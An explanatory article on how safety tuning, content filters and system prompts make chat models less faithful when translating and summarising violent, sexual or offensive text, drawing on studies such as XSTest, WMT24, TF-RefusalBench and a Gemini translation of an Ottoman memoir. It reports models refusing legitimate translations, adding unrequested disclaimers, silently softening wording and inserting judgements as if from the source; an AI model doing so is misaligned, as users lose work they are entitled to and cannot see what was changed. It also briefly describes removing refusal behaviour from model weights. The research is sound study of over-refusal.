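# How refusals and safety tuning make chat models less faithful in translation and fiction

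## What should a translation keep, and what does safety tuning add to a chat model?

Chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large language models that developers have trained to answer requests in conversation. People ask them to translate contracts and subtitles, summarise court papers and write stories. Developers also train these models to decline or tone down harmful material, which can conflict with those tasks. A novel may contain a slur, a witness statement may describe an assault, and a thriller may need a convincing villain. A model trained to keep such material out of its answers may also leave it out of the translation or story.

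The outputs in those cases lack faithfulness, which is how far an output keeps the meaning, tone, force and completeness of the source text the user supplies. Translation, summary and paraphrase are transformation tasks, because the user provides the content and asks the model only to rework it. Fiction often has no source text, and then faithfulness means how closely the output follows the writer's brief.

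In an invented line from a French novel, a tenant shouts at his landlord, "Tais-toi, vieux crapaud !" A faithful English version is "Shut up, you old toad!" A softened one is "Please be quiet, sir", which keeps the request for silence but drops the insult and the anger. A model might also translate the line faithfully but add a note, which the novelist never wrote, that the phrase is disrespectful to older people. Or it might reply that it cannot help with insulting language, which leaves the reader without a translation but aware that it is missing.

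A faithful translator can still use their own taste. "Toad" may be less insulting in English than "crapaud" is in French, so a good translator might prefer "old goat". But choosing a milder word because it is milder is unfaithful. Readers can rarely tell the reason for a choice from one line, because a model that writes "be quiet" may just be bad at translating slang.

### From mapping sentences to following requests

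Older translation programs could not refuse a text. Engineers first wrote rules for them, then trained statistical and later neural systems on pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. In *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, the GDELT Project contrasts these systems with chat models, drawing on its work with world news. An older system attempts any article, even if the result borders on gibberish. GDELT describes such systems as neutral, which slightly overstates their neutrality. A system trained on the work of squeamish translators would pick up their squeamishness, although it would not stop halfway through a text and apologise.

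A chat model translates because the user asks it to. The same model also answers medical questions and writes code, and the same safety training covers all these tasks. When a user asks for a translation of a threat, the model therefore applies habits that developers trained into it mostly with other requests in mind.

### How developers teach a model to decline

Safety tuning is training after the main training run that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or moderate its answers to them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021), an early statement of its aims, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. "Helpful" meant making a clear attempt at the task, and "harmless" included not being offensive or discriminatory. The old toad example puts these two criteria in tension, because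 doing the task properly requires writing something rude. Askell and colleagues expected the criteria to conflict, but they had in mind a user who wants help with a harmful act.

Training usually starts with imitation. Developers pair harmful prompts with polite refusals and mix these pairs into a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers. The model then adjusts its parameters to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average across all the examples. For a single example the loss is

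$$\text{loss} = -\log p(a_1 \mid q) - \log p(a_2 \mid q, a_1) - \dots - \log p(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Here q is the prompt, the a's are the successive pieces of the example answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to each piece after the prompt and the pieces before it. Ordinary pairs and refusal pairs go through the same calculation, so the model learns "I can't help with that" in the same way as any other good answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which describes this way of training, cites work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues in which a share of about 5% refusals was often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) cites a further finding from Bianchi's group that a model trained on too many safety examples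 starts to refuse benign requests.

The next stage of training uses human ratings. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and then rank competing outputs for the same prompt. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The paper's breakdown of the customer prompts behind the rankings doesn't list translation as a separate category. Rewriting made up 6.6% of the prompts and summarising 4.2%, compared with 45.6% for generating new text.

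A model trained this way learns its raters' preferences, including ones nobody intended to teach. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's previous assistant often dodged controversial questions, and that after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts.

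As a remedy, Bai and colleagues replaced human ratings of harmlessness with an AI model's ratings, guided by roughly ten written principles. Before the rating stage, the model also critiques and rewrites its own drafts, and the rewrites become training examples. One instruction is to remove all "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". That is sensible for a draft that explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi, but it would sanitise a translation of a racist speech. Bai and colleagues applied it to answers to prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, and they did not test how far the habit spreads to tasks such as translation. They also wanted the assistant to explain its objections instead of dodging, which is an improvement in conversation but probably a nuisance when added to a translation.

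OpenAI has since moved away from training models to choose between full compliance and flat refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5, which grades the answer instead of guessing at the user's intent. Each response i gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

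$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

In training, an unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets little. In the paper's tests, this training made models more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can favor a less faithful translation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faithful rendering of an abusive letter scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while a toned-down rendering scores 0.7 and 1. The toned-down version gets the higher total score, 0.7 to 0.4. This result depends on the written policy behind the safety score. If that policy attributes the abuse to the letter's author, the faithful version scores 1 for safety and gets the higher total, 1 to 0.7.

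### The filter outside the model

Some translations are blocked by a content filter, not because of the model's training. The filter is a separate classifier that blocks a prompt or an output regardless of what the model would have done. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, its Azure service for OpenAI models runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of these classifiers.

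Google's Gemini scores prompts in four categories: hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit content. Each category gets one score for how probable the harm is and another for how severe. Tekgürler (2025) ran into this filter while using Gemini to translate an Ottoman prisoner's memoir, and reproduces the scores for one blocked prompt in *LLMs for Translation*. Gemini blocked the prompt for sexually explicit content, which it scored at 0.77 for probability and 0.82 for severity. The harassment scores, 0.46 and 0.21, were too low to block it. Tekgürler complains that companies disclose little about how such systems work or what counts as inappropriate.

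A programmer can often tell that a filter has acted, because Microsoft returns either an error or a response labeled "content_filter". Someone using a finished app sees only what the app's maker chose to display, perhaps a blank or a stock apology. A model's own refusal can look the same. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put 250 harmless questions to several chat models. Nearly all of GPT-4's outright refusals were some form of "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

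The app's maker may also have contributed to the refusal through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Röttger and colleagues found that a small model from the French company Mistral fully refused 0.8% of the harmless questions without a system prompt, and 9.6% with one telling it to be careful. So the apology under an untranslated paragraph may come from the model's training, a filter or an instruction that the user cannot see.

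### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "The toad croaked" uses the word "toad". "'Toad' has four letters" mentions it, and so does a report that the tenant said "toad". In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trace the discussion to the logicians Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine and ask whether language models can tell use from mention.

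Their test material was counterspeech, replies that repeat a hateful or false claim in order to rebut it. GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation. The models also judged whether each rebuttal was itself hateful or misleading. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the rebuttals where it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are out of date. The link between the two mistakes is the more useful finding, because it suggests how models come to treat quoted abuse as abuse.

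Tekgürler calls it debatable whether translation counts as use or mention, but insists that it at least resembles mention. The resemblance is strong in a courtroom, where nobody thinks an interpreter who translates a threat is making one. But a translation usually arrives without quotation marks or a "he said", so once someone copies it out of the chat, it works like any other sentence. If the tenant himself types in the line about the toad and sends the English to his landlord, he is using the translation to insult him. The words would be the same if someone were only reporting the insult, so the wording can't show whether the translation is use or mention. That depends on who wrote the text and what the user will do with it, and the model may know neither.

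OpenAI has addressed this with a rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the early-2025 version of the company's published guidelines for its models, which restricted some dangerous information and sensitive personal data. A model should not produce such material unprompted, but could transform it when the user had supplied it. Sexual content involving minors was off limits even when the user supplied it. The rule treats most transformation as closer to mentioning content than using it, with an exception for content bad enough that the distinction stops mattering.

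### Over-refusal and the alignment tax

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate, harmless request. In the standard example, Röttger and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke and got a lecture about illegal substances. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

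Later tests use the same design. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), the prompts that a model should answer contain unsafe-sounding words but have a safe meaning. Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that current models have largely solved the original XSTest questions, but this is only modest reassurance for a translator. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless once the model understands it, whereas a death threat in a witness statement is still a death threat when correctly understood. The request is harmless because the user wants the threat translated. A model could therefore pass every test based on misleading vocabulary and still refuse to translate the witness statement.

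The "alignment tax" is the broader worry that training a model to behave well makes it worse at ordinary work. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found little of this tax in large models, but they only placed a long prompt of example conversations in front of each task, and they warned that heavier methods might hurt performance more. A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including French-to-English translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in.

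That drop was a general loss of skill on a standard test set rather than over-refusal, and it would have shown up in sentences with nothing offensive in them. The same training improved faithfulness on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the input contains. On these tasks, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the GPT-3 model it started from.

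### Four ways to fail a source text

Here, a refusal is a response that declines the task, or returns nothing, because of the content. The user loses the whole text but can see that it is missing. A disclaimer is a warning or moral comment that the model adds around a completed task. It is one form of moralising, which is giving ethical lessons or disapproval that the user did not ask for. Wuhrmann and colleagues show both with a single passage from a Swiss criminal ruling. Llama 3.3 declined to process it, Gemma 4 completed the task but added a content warning, and Qwen3 completed it without one. A count of refusals would score Gemma and Qwen the same.

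Softening replaces offensive, violent or emotional wording with something milder, without telling the reader. Someone who reads no French can't tell that "Please be quiet, sir" is a softened translation, and people who don't read the language are the most likely to need one. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to score softening but gave up because the AI models they used as judges could not rate it consistently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists giving a watered-down answer without explanation among the faults of an overcautious model. Anthropic wants the model either to do its best or to make clear where it is holding back, and by that standard an open refusal is better than undisclosed softening.

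An inserted comment is a judgement or correction placed inside the translation as if the source text contained it. The GDELT Project gives the example of a Russian government statement that troops will stay in Ukraine until they have removed all the Nazis. A chat model may translate the sentence and then add, without brackets or a translator's note, that the claim is false and serves to justify an unprovoked invasion. The correction is true, but it reads as part of the statement, so to an analyst searching thousands of translated speeches, the Russian government would appear to admit that its own claim is propaganda.

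## How often do chat models refuse to translate ordinary text?

Refusals are the easiest of these failures to count, because the translation is missing. They are rare on general test sets. The clearest published counts, from March 2024, range from about one sentence in 180 to one in 870. The models tested have since been retired, so these rates are historical. But even rates this low can leave at least one sentence untranslated in most long documents.

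*MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) compared its own translation systems for Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene with commercial ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2. The researchers gave each of these two models 997 general-interest sentences to translate in 20 directions between the four languages and English, for nearly 20,000 translations per model. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of them (0.55%) and PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). The researchers checked every blank by hand and found that the sentences all touched on racial stereotypes, sexual content, manslaughter, drugs or explosives, so the blanks were probably not technical glitches.

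A model that translates a text well into one language may still block it in another. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter when translated into Czech. Perhaps the Czech wording scored just above the filter's threshold and the Polish just below it.

### From one sentence to a whole document

Translation tests count segments, the pieces of text that a system translates one at a time, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Someone translating a report cares whether the whole document comes out. If each segment has the same probability p of a refusal, and one refusal has no bearing on the next, the chance that a document of n segments comes out whole is

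$$P(\text{whole}) = (1-p)^n$$

At GPT-3.5's rate of roughly one refusal in 180 segments, a 300-segment document has about a 19% chance (0.9945 to the power of 300) of being translated without a refusal, so about four documents in five would have at least one gap. At PaLM-2's rate, the chance of no refusals is about 70%.

The formula assumes that refusals are independent, but they almost certainly aren't, because they depend on subject matter and nearby sentences tend to share a subject. A gardening manual may have no sentence that could set off a filter, while a murder trial transcript has one on every page. In the Slavic test, each of the 997 sentences was translated 20 times, so as few as six sentences could account for all 109 of GPT-3.5's blanks.

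If 100 documents of 300 segments each contain 165 refusals in total, the refusal rate is again 0.55%. If the refusals fall at random, about 81 of the documents have a gap. If they are split evenly among five crime novels, each novel loses 33 segments and the other 95 documents are complete. The average rate, which is the same in both cases, can be used to estimate how many segments will be missing from a large mixed collection. But when refusals cluster in crime novels, it overstates the risk for a gardening manual and badly understates it for a crime novel.

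### What set off refusals in 2024

Broader evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which sets a new translation test every year. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024) collected translations from eight general-purpose language models. They showed each model three sample translations first and turned off the randomness in its answers. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, 2024) then searched the translations from English into eight languages for anything other than a plain translation. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each output as a refusal, a set of alternative translations or a translation with commentary. In a manual check, about 90% of the labels were correct.

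Most of the models sometimes refused, but GPT-4 and the open model Aya 23 hardly ever did. Briakou and colleagues found three main triggers: material that looked harmful, material that looked copyrighted, and input that wasn't natural language, such as web links, emojis and code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most sensitive to harm and copyright. When asked to translate into German a line of dialogue in which a character complains that the regular alarms are "shit", it refused because the line might be copyrighted and offered a summary instead. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large more often refused the links and code. Llama 3, given some stock-trading slang, replied that it was not a meaningful English phrase.

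Some refusals, such as declining to translate a web address, are unrelated to safety, so any count that pools all refusals overstates the effect of safety tuning. Briakou and colleagues' breakdown by type of text also pools them. They found that 68% of refusals came from social media posts, but posts also made up more than half of the test's segments. The table compares each text type's share of refusals with its share of the English test, using counts from Kocmi and colleagues.

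| Type of text | Share of refusals | Share of segments | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 68% | 53.3% | 26% |
| Speech transcripts | 18% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Literary | 11% | 20.7% | 25% |
| News | 3% | 14.9% | 24% |

Measured per segment, speech transcripts drew the most refusals for their share of the test. Measured by length, social media did, by a wide margin, because posts are short and the test cut them into many pieces. News came last on either measure. Posts are also where links, emojis and fragments turn up, so the 68% says little about how often a rude post offends a model. (Refusals of deliberately toxic posts are a problem of their own, as *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports.)

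In the study, the share of segments on which at least one of the eight models refused or added something ranged from 5% for German to 13% for Czech. These figures are a rough ceiling on the overall refusal rate, and a typical model's own rate must have been well below them. The models are at least two years old, so their behavior in 2024 is weak evidence about their successors.

### What newer models do

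There appears to be no published count of refusals on general translation for the models of late 2026. The annual machine translation tests aim to measure quality, and some of their methods hide refusals. For the 2025 round, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, ran Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on whole documents where they could, and retried paragraph by paragraph when a translation failed. This is a fair way to get a translation to score, but it means that a document refused at the first attempt can still receive a normal score.

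The organiser announced that the 2026 task would focus on benchmarking open-weight language models, which anyone can download (Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*), but other teams still used closed models in their entries. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate every text eight times, then used Gemini to compare the versions in pairs and pick a winner. If one of the sixteen versions were a refusal, it would almost certainly lose, and the final translation would not show that a model had refused.

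The closest recent figures are for answering questions, not translating. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical knowledge, collected 3,600 answers to open-ended questions in nine languages from each of four models. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 16 times (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused twice, o4-mini once and Gemini 3 Flash never. Models may be more wary of giving medical advice than of translating it, but the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 fits the general impression that outright refusals are becoming less common.

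Chat models still sometimes refuse to translate ordinary text. In *CAT-Translate*, Jinnai (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models to translate a large amount of text between Japanese and English, as training data for smaller translation models. The gpt-oss models occasionally declined passages that they identified as censored content, often abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Jinnai gives no refusal rate, because the aim was to remove the refusals. One filter dropped any pair in which the Japanese was less than half or more than twice as long as the English, which catches a one-line refusal to translate a long abstract. Another dropped outputs that repeated words such as "sorry" or "refuse", which also removed many genuine translations containing those words. Jinnai judged the loss harmless because PubMed is so large. However, the missing abstracts are not a random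 sample, so the smaller models are trained on slightly less of the kind of material that gpt-oss refused.

Some studies report much higher refusal rates, but these probably mostly reflect the model's weakness in the target language. In *Evaluating OpenAI GPT Models for Translation of Endangered Uralic Languages* (2025), 21.2% of responses were direct refusals, and even the best model, o4-mini, refused 8.3% of the time. When a model barely knows a language, a bad translation might be worse than a refusal. Kocmi and colleagues likewise reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to translate into Icelandic at all. The content can't have been the reason, because the same model translated the same English texts into other languages.

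A current chat model probably refuses to translate only a small fraction of a percent of ordinary text, perhaps too little to measure with a test of 1,000 sentences. This estimate doesn't apply to difficult material. Wuhrmann and colleagues found in 2026 that some open-weight models still refuse to translate a significant number of criminal rulings. Some frontier models, however, readily translate plainly harmful text.

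### What a refusal does to the score

People choosing a translation model usually look at its average quality score, which refusals affect in ways that are hard to predict. In the simplest case, a researcher leaves failed segments out of the average, so a model could raise its score by refusing to translate anything difficult.

Failures that are kept in the evaluation still have to be given a score. COMET, a widely used scoring program, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings from the source text, the translation and a human reference translation. Its scores run from 0 to 1. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to score a file of blank lines. The blanks averaged between 0.34 and 0.39, depending on the language pair, while a real system averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A few blanks outscored the real translation of the same sentence.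 Zouhar and colleagues suggest that COMET's training data probably contained no blanks, and they advise setting the score to 0 by hand. A written refusal would probably score no lower than a blank, since fluent sentences unrelated to the source scored between 0.33 and 0.43.

Kot and colleagues used the same version of COMET, so we can estimate the effect of a 0.55% refusal rate. Suppose the translations would have scored 0.90 and the blanks score 0.35. Each refusal then lowers a sentence's score by 0.55, and the average falls by 0.0055 × 0.55, or about 0.003. On their 100-point scale, that is a drop from 90.0 to 89.7. PaLM-2 beat Google Translate by 0.2 points in the same test, so a drop of that size could reverse the ranking of two close systems. But nobody could tell from a score of 89.7 that one sentence in 180 was missing.

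Other scoring programs miss different problems. MetricX predicts the penalty that human annotators would give a translation, from 0 for a perfect one to 25 for the worst. Jinnai found that the 2024 version gives its best score to source text left untranslated. It also penalizes added explanations fairly lightly, so a disclaimer might barely worsen a model's score.

Human annotators are harsher but not necessarily more consistent. For German and Spanish at WMT24, they marked each error, assigned it to a category, and added up the penalties. Briakou and colleagues found that refusals and commentary were put in several categories, mainly "addition", "omission" and "non-translation", with penalties ranging from 5 to 25, so one annotator may penalize a model five times as heavily as another for the same refusal.

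To see how much this mattered, Briakou and colleagues removed every segment on which any model had refused or commented, and ranked the models again. Under an earlier version of MetricX, the order changed in every language except Chinese, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for six of the eight languages, up from two. All four researchers work at Google, whose model gained the most, but Gemini also rose from the second group to the first under human scores for German, as did Claude. Refusals only partly explain the result, since much of what Gemini lost came from offering several translations where the test called for one.

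Claude is the more useful case because most of its departures from plain translation were refusals. Its average penalty from human raters for German was 2.28 with the awkward segments and 1.56 without them, while GPT-4's was 1.58 with them and 1.59 without. Those segments made up about 5% of the test, so the averages imply a penalty of roughly 16 points on each of them for Claude and fewer than 2 for GPT-4. The same calculation with MetricX scores gives Claude a penalty of only about 3.5. These are estimates from rounded figures, but they suggest that MetricX penalized Claude about a quarter as heavily as the human raters did on these segments.

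Kocmi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the best system overall in the official human evaluation, winning nine of the 11 language pairs. It was also the model most inclined to refuse on grounds of harm or copyright, and a single average can't show both facts. Test organisers could publish the refusal rate next to the quality score and list the refused segments, so that a publisher of crime fiction could check whether they resemble its own books.

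## What happens when the text is a criminal ruling or a war memoir?

Refusals become far more common when the source text describes violence or sexual crime. In 2026, Wuhrmann and colleagues found that open-weight models refused up to 7% of requests to translate the most severe passages from Swiss criminal rulings. They ran the models without a separate filter, so these refusals came from the models' training. In 2025, Tekgürler reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro left 23% of the sentences in an Ottoman prisoner's memoir untranslated, mostly because of Google's content filter.

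### How a Swiss court came to measure refusals

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has 40 judges and more than 170 clerks, who deal with 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*. In 2025 the court introduced ChatTF, an internal alternative to ChatGPT that staff use for tasks such as translation and summary. Brunner (2026), the court's head of IT, says in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* that ChatTF anonymises any prompt it sends to a commercial model. Prompts to the open models it offers, Llama 3.3 and the Swiss-built Apertus, don't need to be anonymised. A clerk with a confidential file therefore has good reason to use an open model, and has to accept whatever safety tuning it comes with.

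Brunner and three co-authors, led by Wuhrmann, built a test called TF-RefusalBench to measure how much that tuning gets in the way. They started with more than 15,000 documents that the court's criminal division had issued since 2000. Most of these contain nothing likely to set off a refusal, so they kept only paragraphs of more than 1,000 characters with at least one word from a list of obscene and violent terms, which left 648 extracts.

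Three AI models then compared extracts in pairs and picked the one that described worse harm. To turn these verdicts into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each extract a positive score s. The probability that extract i beats extract j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

An extract with three times the score of another should therefore win three out of four comparisons between them. The researchers kept the 100 extracts with the highest scores. Of these, 89% describe sexual offences or offences against minors, and the rest describe physical violence. If the researchers had picked the extracts that models refuse most often, the results would have depended on which models they tested.

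The 100 extracts were originally in German or French, and the researchers wanted each one in German, French, Italian and English. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages, so the researchers used Grok 4.3, which has weaker safeguards. They paired each of the resulting 400 texts with 13 different requests for a translation or a summary, making 5,200 prompts. Every model answered each prompt three times, giving 15,600 responses per model, of which 7,200 were translations. Three AI judges labelled every response, and the majority decided whether it counted as a refusal or contained a disclaimer.

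| Model | Refusals, translation | Disclaimers, translation | Refusals, summary | Disclaimers, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. GPT-OSS, by contrast, either refused or translated without comment. Qwen never refused or added a warning, which shows that a model can translate this material without doing either. The results don't indicate whether Qwen softened anything.

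### The language and the luck of the draw

Refusals and disclaimers varied widely with the output language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. GPT-OSS's refusal rate varied less, from 4.4% for English to 9.0% for Italian. Disclaimers were most common in English. Gemma added one to 41.2% of its English translations, compared with 20% to 23% in the other languages, and Apertus added one to 20.4%, compared with 2% to 6%. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute this to safety training that covers languages unevenly. Some of the differences may also come from the test itself, since only one version of each extract is an original ruling and the others are Grok's translations, which may be milder or harsher.

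The effect of the instruction's language is easier to isolate, because the passage and the output language stay the same. A clerk who wants a German passage translated into French can write the instruction in either language. The models refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the source text, which is German in this example. That multiplied the odds of a refusal (the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal) by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. A request with a 5% chance of refusal would go up to about 8% with Llama and 12% with GPT-OSS. Clerks can avoid the extra risk by writing the instruction in the language they want to read.

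The same request can get different responses from the same model. In 81.1% of prompt-model combinations, none of the three runs produced a refusal or disclaimer. One run did in 8.2% of combinations, two did in 4.7%, and all three did in 6.0%. Wuhrmann and colleagues calculate that chance accounts for 27% of the variation in refusals and disclaimers combined.

That figure can be reproduced from the percentages above. If k of a prompt's three runs go wrong, the variance within those runs is (k/3)(1 − k/3), which is 2/9 when k is 1 or 2 and zero otherwise. Overall, about 11.9% of responses contained a refusal or disclaimer, so the total variance is 0.119 × 0.881, and the share due to chance is

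$$\frac{(0.082 + 0.047) \times \tfrac{2}{9}}{0.119 \times 0.881} \approx 0.27$$

This share is probably too low. A prompt with a 10% chance of refusal produces no refusals in three runs 73% of the time, and the calculation then treats it as perfectly stable. The usual correction for small groups multiplies the numerator by 3/2, which raises the share to about 41%. With either figure, asking again is often worthwhile, since fewer than a third of the combinations that went wrong at least once went wrong all three times.

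### Telling the model that it works for a court

Wuhrmann and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3.3, the simpler of which was a system prompt. A single sentence telling the model that it was assisting the court halved the refusal rate and also reduced disclaimers. A much longer version that explicitly permitted the model to reproduce disturbing material mainly reduced disclaimers and had less effect on refusals. The researchers tested each version only once on 500 prompts, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

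In smaller models, a similar statement can increase refusals. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four models with about eight billion parameters or fewer on 1,652 paragraphs from the fact sections of Swiss criminal judgments. (One of the researchers, Andrei Kucharavy, also worked on TF-RefusalBench.) The models had to extract the key information, with and without an opening statement that the user worked for a national supreme court. The statement raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 19.0% to 40.3% across three languages, and from 18.8% to 69.0% in English alone. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, with smaller increases in English and German. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 almost never refused, with or without the statement.

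Kucherenko and colleagues also found that claiming to be a defence lawyer increased refusals on a standard set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Gemma and Apertus, these polite professional claims led to more refusals than a typical jailbreak prompt. The cause is unclear, but because anyone can claim to work for a court, such claims may resemble the manipulation attempts that safety training teaches models to resist.

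The two results are compatible because the studies used different models, tasks and wording. Wuhrmann and colleagues gave the model a role in the system prompt, while Kucherenko and colleagues had the user claim one in the request. So a court can't assume that the sentence that helped Llama 3.3 will help the model it runs. Kucherenko and colleagues adapted their wording from prompts that a national supreme court uses, so at least one court may be making its model's refusals worse.

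The second remedy in the TF-RefusalBench study removed the refusal behaviour from Llama's weights. This ended refusals on the benchmark and cut disclaimers by about a third, with almost no loss of translation quality. But on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A similarly altered version of the same model that was already public reached 82.5%. The study's altered model also scored 7.1 points lower on a test of truthfulness. A court that keeps the model on its own machines and controls who can use it might reasonably accept these risks, but using it in a public app would be reckless.

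### The missing measure of softening

The table leaves out softening because the judges' labels for it were so inconsistent. Wuhrmann and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is how often the judges agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Kappa was about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers. For softening, it was 0.40 in summaries and 0.05 in translations.

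Kappa for translations is low partly because the judges rarely reported softening, and kappa tends to be low for rare labels. Llama may have rarely softened its translations, or the judges may have missed the softening.

Summaries gave a stronger hint of a problem. One judge flagged 12.3% of the original Llama's summaries as softened, compared with 3.7% of those by the altered version that never refused. This comparison is shaky because summaries leave things out by design and the two versions wrote summaries of different lengths. But the researchers also read some of the outputs and found that the original Llama sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the altered version included. A clerk using such a summary to decide whether to read the full case could underestimate how serious the case is.

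### What the figures mean for a court

TF-RefusalBench is good for comparing models because it tests each one on the same passages in the same languages, but it doesn't measure how often court staff will meet a refusal on an ordinary day. When Wuhrmann and colleagues ran summary requests on all 648 extracts, refusals and disclaimers were concentrated among the most severe extracts and rare outside the top 100. All five models were open-weight, so the leading closed models might do better or worse.

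Smaller models may still refuse text from ordinary cases. Kucherenko and colleagues chose judgments by searching for terms for particular offences, without ranking them by severity, and Llama 3.1 refused nearly a fifth of the paragraphs even without the statement about the supreme court. A lawyer who runs a model of that size on a laptop for confidentiality may see far more refusals than the Swiss court does with its larger model.

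At the Swiss court, a refused translation mostly causes delay. The clerks know the official languages and use the models for drafts, which they can check against the original. Brunner's rules require a professional at the court to always make the decision. A lawyer who can't read the source text has no such protection and may have to wait for a human translator while a deadline approaches.

Clerks can easily delete disclaimers, but only after reading them, and Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that staff may see them as attempts to influence how they judge the case. In one of their examples, the German passage uses the verb form for reported speech, which marks it as somebody's account. Gemma's summary opened by calling the events a horrific act of abuse, with no sign that this was an allegation, even though the defendant may be appealing because he denies it.

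### Osman Agha's missing sentences

Osman Agha of Timișoara was an Ottoman subject who spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria during the wars of the late seventeenth century. His memoirs, which he finished in 1724 and which survive in a single manuscript, describe his capture, his treatment by his captors, several love affairs and his escape in disguise. Native Turkish speakers today can't readily understand Ottoman Turkish, and few translations of Ottoman sources exist. Tekgürler, a historian at Stanford, had heard that colleagues were using chat models to translate their sources, and wanted to know how safety measures would affect the translation of a text like this.

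Tekgürler paired 755 sentences from the Ottoman text with a published English translation and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the Ottoman sentences one at a time. On the first pass, 208 sentences (27%) came back untranslated. Models sometimes fail for no obvious reason, so Tekgürler sent these sentences again. Gemini translated 34 of them, which left 174, or 23% of the total.

To check whether Gemini struggled because the language is so rare, Tekgürler repeated the test with a German translation from 1954. Gemini failed to translate 363 of 1,699 sentences on the first pass, and the filter still blocked 327 (19%) after the second. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but the counts give 19% and 23%.) German is one of the best-supported languages, so the content must have been the main cause.

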